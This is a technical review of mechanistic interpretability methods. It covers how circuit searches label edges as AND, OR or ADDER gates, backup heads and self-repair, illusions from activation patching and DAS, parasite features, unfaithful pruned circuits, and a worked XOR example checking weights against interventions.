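They then compared noising alone with a combined method, which scores each edge by both its noising and denoising effects. They used the indirect object task and two others. In one, the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the other, it must complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". At equal sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges, deleting the combined circuits hurt the model more than deleting the noising circuits. The gap was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

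The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits per method and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. On average, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits with 1,000 edges, and the table shows by how much.

| Task | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
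| Greater number | 23.6 | 4.4 | 97.5 |
| Agreement | 19.7 | 5.7 | 108.2 |

They report these differences but not the total number of disagreements, so it is unclear how much of the variation the combined method removes.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and EdgePruning, and clearly more faithful only for EAP. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is largely theoretical and that these results make it hard to show their circuits are superior. The lack of improvement is consistent with their theory, because extra OR edges should matter only when the gate's other edges are missing.

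The gates ACDC found on the indirect object task fit the known roles of the heads fairly well. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads, while AND gates mostly combined different roles. The final output was an ADDER gate over the three name mover heads, which copy the right name. However, the proportions of the gate types depended on the search method, so they cannot be treated as properties of the model. ACDC found similar numbers of OR, AND and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges.

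### When the label depends on the experiment

Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates, but their definitions leave out inhibition. Suppose C is on only if A is on and B is off. The clean prompt turns A on and B off, and the corrupted prompt does the reverse. Noising either sender switches C off, and denoising either one alone does not switch it on. Both edges therefore get the label AND, although B inhibits C. The label is correct in that C needs both senders to have their clean values, but anyone who read it as "A AND B" would get the sign of B's weight wrong.

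An XOR gate can instead be mistaken for an ADDER gate. If both senders are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, XOR gives 0 in both runs. Changing one sender in either run gives 1, so both edges look like ADDER edges. The test that removes two edges would expose this mistake, because changing both senders gives 0 again, whereas an ADDER gate would show a larger effect.

Some attention heads also lower the score of the right answer. KL divergence rises whether a change helps or hurts, so such a head can get the same label as a helpful one. With a signed score, a circuit can appear more than 100% faithful because it leaves out the harmful heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

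If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, many are mislabeled OR. Chen and colleagues measured this error by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The error was acceptably small when the sizes were about equal, so they use circuits of equal size throughout.

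But if the two circuits have the same number of edges, the rule must find as many AND edges as OR edges. Suppose a model has 60 ADDER edges, 30 AND edges and 10 OR edges. A perfect noising circuit has 90 edges and a perfect denoising circuit has 70. To match the noising circuit's size, the denoising search has to add 20 incorrect edges. If none of these are in the noising circuit, the rule reports 30 OR edges, of which 20 are wrong.

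A neuron's gate label can depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, even when its weights stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, noising either the head or the embedding of "Peace" breaks the circuit, and denoising only one of them does not restore it, so the two form an AND gate. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", denoising the head is enough to restore "Prize". The head's edge then appears in both the noising and denoising circuits, which makes it an ADDER edge. The edge from "Peace" appears in neither because its value never changes.

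Exchanging the clean and corrupted prompts turns every noising experiment into a denoising experiment, so every AND label becomes OR and vice versa. Either prompt in a pair about the Colosseum and the Louvre could be the clean one. An AND label therefore means little unless one also names the prompts and specifies which one is clean.

The choice of output measure can change which gate is inferred. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead in logits over its only rival, and the lead is zero without them. The right answer has a probability of 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Noising one head lowers the probability by 4.5 percentage points, while denoising one raises it by 45. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.04 and 0.86, so any threshold between these values makes the two heads look like an OR gate. In logits, each head contributes 3 in both directions,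 so the gate is correctly identified as an ADDER. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it is nearly linear in the residual stream.

### Backup heads

Redundant components are the main practical reason to look for OR gates. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to contribute, and Wang and colleagues named the eight most influential backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended more to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

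Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as imperfect OR gates. They cite an earlier finding that later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% visible in an ablation experiment.

However, backup heads differ from an ordinary OR gate because the main head normally keeps them inactive. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this preemption and contrasts it with overdetermination, where several causes are active at once and each is sufficient on its own. The difference affects which experiments work. Suppose a main head outputs 1 whenever the prompt contains the right information, and a backup head outputs 0.7 if the information is present but the main head is off. Their outputs are added together.

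| Experiment | Main head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising the main head | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Noising the backup head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising the main head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising the backup head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both directions reveal the main head, so it is labeled ADDER, but they miss the backup head because its clean value is zero and copying a zero into the corrupted run changes nothing. Comparing the two circuits can therefore miss the kind of redundancy that researchers describe as an OR gate. This is an extreme case, because real backup heads have some output in the clean run.

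Ablating the main head first can reveal the backup head. Mueller also recommends adding high activations to inactive components, which would reveal the backup head by raising the total from 0 to 0.7. Overdetermined causes are harder to find by ablation because there is no obvious component to remove first, and testing every combination takes too long in a large model. Mueller suggests more varied data as a partial remedy. For example, a neuron that detects geography terms and one that detects political terms may seem interchangeable on questions about countries but not on other questions.

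Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one can be measured. The OR gates of Chen and colleagues may be examples of overdetermination, but mismatched circuit sizes or a saturated output measure could also produce the OR labels.

### Repair without a backup

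A model can also recover from an ablation without another component taking over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on general text. They compared each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much the logit actually changed after the ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3.

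They found such repair in many later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. An OR label based on the average over many prompts can therefore be wrong for many of them.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and normalisation enlarges the rest by 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.29 without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though this figure is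 only a rough guide.

Some neurons contribute to repair because they normally cancel part of a head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for a large share of the repair, but that these neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

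Attention heads can do the same. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied heads in GPT-2 small that lower a token's logit if earlier components predict it and it has already appeared in the text. On the indirect object task, two of these heads normally counteract the name movers. When the name movers are removed, the two heads have less to suppress. This weaker suppression, rather than backup, accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

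Even the true backup heads may not be specialised for that role. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in ordinary text. The heads began to copy names on the indirect object task too when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers receive. Both groups of heads may respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove before it reaches the backup heads.

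### Different edges, same mechanism

If several edges are interchangeable, a search can keep different ones each time it runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences reflect different computations. In the main task, the model copies from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it must predict "D". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the tokens are in the training data, and added a control condition with tokens sampled by frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

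The circuits were probably less specialised than they looked. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Different bands produced different edges, but repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger.

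To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models for which ablations had already confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the tests detected the difference. The negative result for the frequency bands is therefore evidence against a difference, though it does not rule out very small effects or differences between token positions or between features within a component.

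The differences between bands appeared only when the researchers kept exactly the edges ACDC had selected. A common alternative keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them was selected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made poor circuits look faithful. Any gate label based on such an evaluation is doubtful, because the extra edges can supply the missing inputs.

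Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most repeated searches. This makes circuits more stable, but it can remove an OR gate altogether. If a gate has five interchangeable senders and each search keeps one at random, there is a 48% chance that three searches will keep three different senders, and a majority vote would then drop all five. In the researchers' experiments, a circuit with only the majority edges performed well, which suggests that most of the edges left out were dispensable.

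### Checking an inferred gate against the weights

Weights can show whether an inferred gate is possible. Apart from normalisation, the logits are linear in the final residual stream, so two heads' direct effects on the logits add together and cannot form an AND or OR gate. If ablating one of the heads barely changes the output, the explanation must involve normalisation, a saturated output measure or another component's response to the ablation.

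An **AND** gate requires a threshold or a multiplication somewhere between the senders and the output. A neuron provides a threshold if its weights and bias satisfy the inequalities for AND. An attention head multiplies its queries by its keys, and its attention fractions by its values. One sender that affects the queries and another that affects the keys can therefore form an AND gate. If both senders affect the same input of the head, their contributions add up, and a later step such as the softmax has to provide the threshold.

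Chen and colleagues report an AND gate in which previous-token heads and duplicate token heads both feed an induction head. Duplicate token heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang and colleagues had found that previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, and that no head has a significant effect through the queries. We can therefore test the gate by computing the effective weights from the duplicate token heads to the induction head's query, key and value inputs. If none of these weights is sizeable, the gate could not work as drawn, though the duplicate token heads might still act through another component.

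**OR.** Interchangeable senders should write in similar directions, but only the components that the receiver takes as input need to match. Two senders with the output vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have a cosine of only 0.36, but both contribute 3 to a receiver with the input vector (1, 0, 0). They are interchangeable for this receiver but not for one that takes input along the second dimension. Each sender must also be strong enough to activate the receiver alone, and something has to limit their combined effect. A ReLU neuron does not limit it, because its output keeps rising as inputs are added. The toy OR gate of Chen and colleagues therefore uses 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which never exceeds 1. In an attention head, the softmax can limit the combined effect, since no attention fraction can exceed 1.

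The copy scores of the indirect object heads show how weights can distinguish components that both seem to provide redundancy. Wang and colleagues found that the three name movers scored above 95%, so they nearly always strongly promote the name they attend to. The heads that work against them score 98% when the sign of their value-output product is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads therefore suppress the names they attend to and cannot replace the name movers. If their activity improves the answer after an ablation, it must be because they suppress the right name less.

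McDougall and colleagues found the same sign in a broader check of one of these opposing heads. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. They also tested whether the head attends to tokens that the model is about to predict. They used each token's output vector as the query and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. The matching token scored highest 95.7% of the time. When they removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on general text remained.

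Wang and colleagues examined the eight backup heads' attention patterns and outputs on the task's sentences. Computing a copy score for each head would be a simple further test, because a head that can take over from a name mover should have a high positive score. But a high score would not be enough to establish an OR gate. Two of the backup heads attend equally to both names, so even if they copied perfectly, they would promote the wrong name as much as the right one. To replace a name mover, a head must also have query and key weights that make it attend to the right name when the name movers are gone.

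## Errors in intervention evidence and what weights reveal about them

An intervention can change a network's output exactly as a circuit claim predicts even when the claim is false. This has happened with patched directions, learned mappings between networks and algorithms, and pruned circuits. Reading the weights can expose many of these errors, but often only if the reading includes parts of the network that the claim leaves out.

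### A patch that opens a new pathway

One can patch a single direction in a component's activations, rather than the whole component, and leave all perpendicular directions unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch changes the output in the predicted way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can combine two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs but has no effect through later weights. The other could change the output but is normally dormant because its value is the same for both inputs.

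Their toy network has one input, three hidden neurons and one output, with no nonlinear function. The weights from the input are 1, 0 and 1, and the weights to the output are 0, 2 and 1. An input of 1 therefore gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first neuron's weight to the output is 0 and the second neuron's value is always 0.

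Suppose we patch from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first neuron's values differ by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two neurons. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. Patching the third neuron would give the same output, but this patch doesn't change that neuron.

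Multiplying the weights through this one direction would not expose the error:

| Direction | Weight from the input | Weight to the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | −1.41 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the unpatched network, the second direction cancels the first. The patch changes only one of them, so the first direction looks as good as the third. A structural test therefore has to cover the whole hidden layer.

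Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the order of the names to the residual stream, and name mover heads in later layers use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, but Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction there that seemed to encode the order.

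This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps them to only 768 dimensions. The matrix's null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the row space, and only the row-space part of an activation affects the layer's output. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues split it into a null-space part and a row-space part and patched along each separately. If patching along the row-space part alone has little effect, the original patch depended on the part of the activations that the output matrix maps to zero.

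The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name leads on average after the patch.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 13.9% |

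When the researchers removed the null-space part of each direction, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The two tests differ slightly because every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component. For the residual stream, the researchers used the null space of the three name movers' query matrices, which assumes that the name movers are the right components to examine.

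The weights alone would not have singled out the MLP direction. Its null-space part has a length of 0.65, whereas that of a random direction of length 1 would be about 0.87. The researchers also had to run the model to learn that the null-space part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part did.

They then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer learned anything about name order. They expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

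A successful weight edit can mislead in the same way. ROME, a method for overwriting a fact in a language model, adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the interventions almost completely failed to produce the new fact. This may explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

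### Whether the null-space check is fair

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful direction can also have a large null-space part.

In the toy network, for example, the third neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched only the row-space part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The check would therefore reject the only neuron that carries the signal.

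The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading direction, so the check ranks the two in the wrong order. But these figures use the row-space part at its reduced length. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for patching a direction requires, both directions keep their full effect. The toy network has only one output, so its row space is a single line and both parts lie on it. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, but a layer with 768 outputs does not have this problem.

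Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. In their own study of a larger model, patches usually produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. They add that a large relative change in the lead may mean little. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by noting that several components often share a signal. A component that removes nearly half the lead would then matter, since three of them could change the answer.

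Makelov and colleagues learned a direction that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Another criticism is that they trained and tested each such direction on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for other facts. This criticism does not apply to the experiment on name order, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

The reply shows that the null-space check cannot prove a direction unfaithful, but it doesn't support the claim about the MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the patches succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, which is better evidence against the claim than the null-space check. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain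 two meaningful directions that cancel, but consider this unlikely to be true of every MLP layer between communicating components.

### Joining two directions that are both in use

A direction can mislead even if it has no component that later weights map to zero. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature and treat the earlier illusion as a special case.

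They imagine adding a neuron to a language model whose activation, g, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but which has no outgoing weights. Let n be the activation along a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose n is −1 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and that the model would choose a plural verb if n were positive.

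Suppose we now describe the activations by g and n − g instead of g and n. If we patch g from the second sentence into the first, g rises from −1 to 1. The patch keeps n − g at 0, so n also rises to 1 and the model continues with "are". This makes it look as if gender determines the number of the verb. Patching along a single direction in the original space could not produce this result here, because it can move n by at most half the difference in g, from −1 to 0. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

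They found this false connection between gender and number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. They also tested a more plausible claim, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. A successful patch from "18 + 11" into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed for this variable, but the more flexible map worked.

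Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests the model does not need them, though self-repair could hide some of the damage.

Even without self-repair, a component that changes the answer when patched can seem unnecessary when removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and removal measure different quantities. If a component has activation α and an effective weight β to the output, patching changes the output by β times the difference in α between the two inputs. Removing the component's weights changes the output by −β times α on the current input.

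For example, suppose a positive output means "yes". Two components each add 2 on input A and −2 on input B, while the rest of the network adds −1 on A and 1 on B.

| Experiment | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | −3 |
| Patch one component from the other input | −1 | 1 |
| Remove one component's weights | 1 | −1 |

The network uses both components, and patching either one reverses the answer, but removing either one does not. The small loss of accuracy in Llama is therefore not enough to show that its carry feature is a parasite.

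Effective weights can help separate these explanations. Both components in the example have nonzero weights to the output. To check for a parasite feature, one would take the average difference in activation between inputs with and without a carry and compute its dot product with the direction that steers the answer. A value near zero would mean the carry information has no direct connection to that direction. The maps by Sutter, Yao and colleagues fit this pattern, because inputs separate along one diagonal and outputs along the perpendicular one. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. A later layer could still connect perpendicular directions, so one would also have to check the indirect paths.

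### Mappings that can match almost any algorithm

Linear maps can create false matches, and more flexible maps make the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons for the algorithm's steps.

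One can understand the result by following a single patch:

1. Since every input has its own activation, a flexible mapping can identify the input and work out the algorithm's intermediate value.
2. The patch replaces this value with the one from another input.
3. To continue running the network, one has to convert the result back into an activation. The mapping can use any activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

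The mapping therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data.

In practice, researchers could often learn such a mapping. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect object task that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, patches gave the answer predicted by the algorithm 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear mappings came close to this accuracy only once the model had finished training.

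The flexible mapping failed when tested on names absent from its training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, but other false matches might still pass.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues do not test whether requiring agreement with the weights would solve the problem. One cannot compute an effective weight for a variable that has no direction of its own and is a complicated function of many activations. One could instead compare a layer's calculation with a step of the algorithm by using flexible mappings before and after the layer. But the mappings could make up for any mismatch, so even random weights might pass.

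Agreement with the weights therefore blocks the argument only if researchers decide what counts as a feature, such as a neuron or a direction, before the test and do not adjust that choice to make the test succeed. In a random network, the effective weights between such features should then be no larger than expected by chance. Limiting the mapping provides much of the protection, but parasite features show that restricting it to linear maps is not enough. Researchers still need the weights to check whether the part that distinguishes inputs connects to the part that changes the output.

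Researchers who count only directions as features could also miss real features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have nonlinear representations. This is only modest reassurance, since most searches have used linear methods.

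### Circuits created by what was removed

Pruning also searches through many interventions, because each candidate circuit is the original network with a different set of parts removed. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tests whether Gao and colleagues' pruning method finds circuits that reflect what weight-sparse models compute. Its author trained two-layer transformers on simple stories, and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that these circuits look interpretable.

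The author then gave the method a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the model had to continue with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Removing parts of a model can create a new ability. For example, let g be 1 for male names and −1 for female ones. Suppose one node adds 2g to the lead of "is" over "when", and another subtracts 2g. Together they have no effect. If we remove the second node, the first one makes the model choose "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The removal doesn't change the first node's weights, and someone who reads them will describe that node's effect correctly. Their description of the original model is wrong only because it leaves out the second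 node.

The surviving weights in the pruned circuits were also real and readable. Checking the omitted edges could reveal the error, but rechecking the surviving weights would not. In this example, a reader who checked the omitted edges would find an omitted node that is active on the same inputs and has an equally large weight of the opposite sign. This check is easier in sparse models because each node has few edges.

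Three other comparisons between pruned and original models exposed similar problems:

- **Attention.** In the original model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" omitted the head's queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. The omitted query and key weights would have shown that the circuit left out how the model finds the name.
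- Some nodes changed their role. One was positive on male names in the original model and near zero elsewhere, but in the pruned model it was negative on female names. Removing an input that adds the same amount for every name could have this effect. Another node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.
- **New prompts.** In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The author pruned a model using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit could then succeed by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name.

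The author repeated the last experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of these circuits used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied on that rule alone.

Part of the problem may come from replacing removed activations with zero. Gao and colleagues had used averages, but the post's author switched to zero because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. The author acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who appears to be one of the original researchers praised the post's comparisons of nodes and attention patterns, but was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, because "our experiments"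 had generally found the opposite.

Layer normalisation is another possible cause, because it amplifies whatever remains after part of the network is removed, as it does in self-repair. Keeping the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. These circuits handled sentences with two names of the same gender better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scaling factors did not solve the problem.

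Another commenter proposed choosing the removed nodes adversarially. Once the nodes to keep are selected, an optimiser searches for the combination of other nodes to remove and restore that makes the circuit perform worst. In the example with two cancelling nodes, it would restore the second one and the circuit would fail. The commenter recommends using the same combination for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise the optimiser could also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

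The author concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training sparse models is a mistake. The results also do not refute every circuit Gao and colleagues described. Their bracket circuit predicted errors that also occurred in the unpruned model, which supports the circuit in a way that a low loss after pruning could not.

### Activations outside their normal range

Interventions can also produce combinations of activations that never occur when the network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose normal values fill a circle. In a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Patching the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues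 prove that some patches of this kind leave the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

They also measured activations under three common methods, including a version of DAS. In each case, the changed activations differed more from normal ones than samples of normal activations differed from each other. The earlier conclusions may still be right. A change that lies entirely in the null space of the next weight matrix, for instance, has no effect on that matrix's output. Other changes can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these may produce the predicted answer or alter unmeasured behaviour.

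The weights and biases can show where this might happen. Suppose the next layer has a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 from both activations and a bias of −1.5. Within the circle, the weighted inputs add up to at most about 1.41, so the neuron is always off. At (1, 1) they add up to 2, and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the patch succeeds because of this neuron, its success is not evidence of how the network normally works. Detecting this requires both the neuron's weights and the normal range of its inputs.

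While training the alignment, Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing activations that strayed from normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought patched activations closer to normal without making the patches less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a modified version also made the patches work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present the method as a first step.

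Keeping patched activations normal would not rule out parasite features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the direction steering the output may already be active on some inputs, so the patched activation can resemble one the model naturally produces for a different sentence.

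## Combining weights and interventions on one worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1, and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 2.5)

The network's output is h₁ − 2h₂ + 10h₃. The first two units form a standard XOR network, which Jurafsky and Martin present in *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), following Goodfellow and colleagues. The third unit adds a large weight that has no effect on ordinary inputs.

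The claim to check is that the network computes XOR as "OR but not AND", with h₁ as the OR gate and h₂ as the AND gate.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible input, so it proves that the network computes XOR. It doesn't yet show that the network does so in the way the claim describes.

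### What the three units do

The second unit is an exact AND, but the first is not an exact OR, because it gives 2 when both inputs are on. It counts the active inputs. This explains the output weight of −2. If h₁ gave 1 for (1, 1), a weight of −1 from h₂ would bring the output to zero, and a weight of −2 would make it −1. On these inputs, h₁ equals OR + AND, so

h₁ − 2h₂ = (OR + AND) − 2 AND = OR − AND

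The phrase "OR but not AND" therefore describes the calculation correctly, but no single unit computes the OR, which equals h₁ − h₂.

Ablating h₂ by setting it to zero changes nothing on the first three inputs, where it is already zero, but raises the output from 0 to 2 on (1, 1). Someone who tested only the first three inputs would conclude that h₂ plays no part, although its connection to the output is visible in the weights. Replacing h₂ with its average over those three inputs would not help, because that average is also zero. The average over all four inputs is 0.25, and substituting it would lower the output by 0.5 on each of the first three, but computing that average requires running the network on (1, 1).

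The third unit never activates on these inputs, because its weighted sum is at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. We can find this out by running the network or by combining the unit's bias with the range of its inputs. A ranking by output weight would still put this unit first, because its weight is the largest, five times the size of the second unit's.

If the inputs come from earlier ReLU neurons, they can exceed 1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the hidden values are 3, 2 and 0.5, and the output is 3 − 4 + 5 = 4. Without h₃ it would be −1. This refutes the broader claim that the network detects whether exactly one input is active, but not the original claim, which covers only inputs of 0 and 1. An intervention could also switch h₃ on by accident. If a researcher doubled a on the input (1, 1) to measure its influence, most of the change in the output would come from h₃, which is otherwise always off.

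### The check in order

The same check works for other circuits if one takes the steps in this order:

1. State the claim as predictions.
2. Compute the weights between the named parts, along with the biases.
3. Name the gates and give their margins.
4. Choose interventions for which rival readings predict different results.
5. Account for the weights that the claim leaves out.

Predictions should specify the inputs, the change to the network and the expected output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a word such as "circuit" or "mechanism" can refer to different quantities and kinds of intervention, making results hard to compare. It also helps to write down what a rival reading predicts. For example, setting h₂ to zero on (1, 1) would give an output of 1 if h₁ were an exact OR, but 2 if h₁ counts the active inputs.

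Some claims fail at the second step. A positive weight from h₂ to the output would refute "but not AND" without any experiment.

Each of the first two units has a sum of zero on at least one input, so as threshold gates both have a margin of zero. The network can still tolerate small input errors, because ReLU units turn them into small output errors, which may not affect the next component. Let s be the sum of the two inputs. The output equals s up to s = 1 and then 2 − s up to s = 2.5. If a later component treats any output above 0.5 as "true", the answer is right as long as s is within 0.5 of its correct value. The whole network therefore tolerates an error of just under 0.25 in each input.

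For the fourth step, the most useful experiment is to set h₂ to zero on (1, 1), because the result of 2 rules out the exact OR. Other reasonable-looking experiments are uninformative. For example, patching any hidden unit between (0, 1) and (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, even for h₁, which carries the answer, because all three units have the same values on both inputs. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in language models and report that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than patching. In their early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

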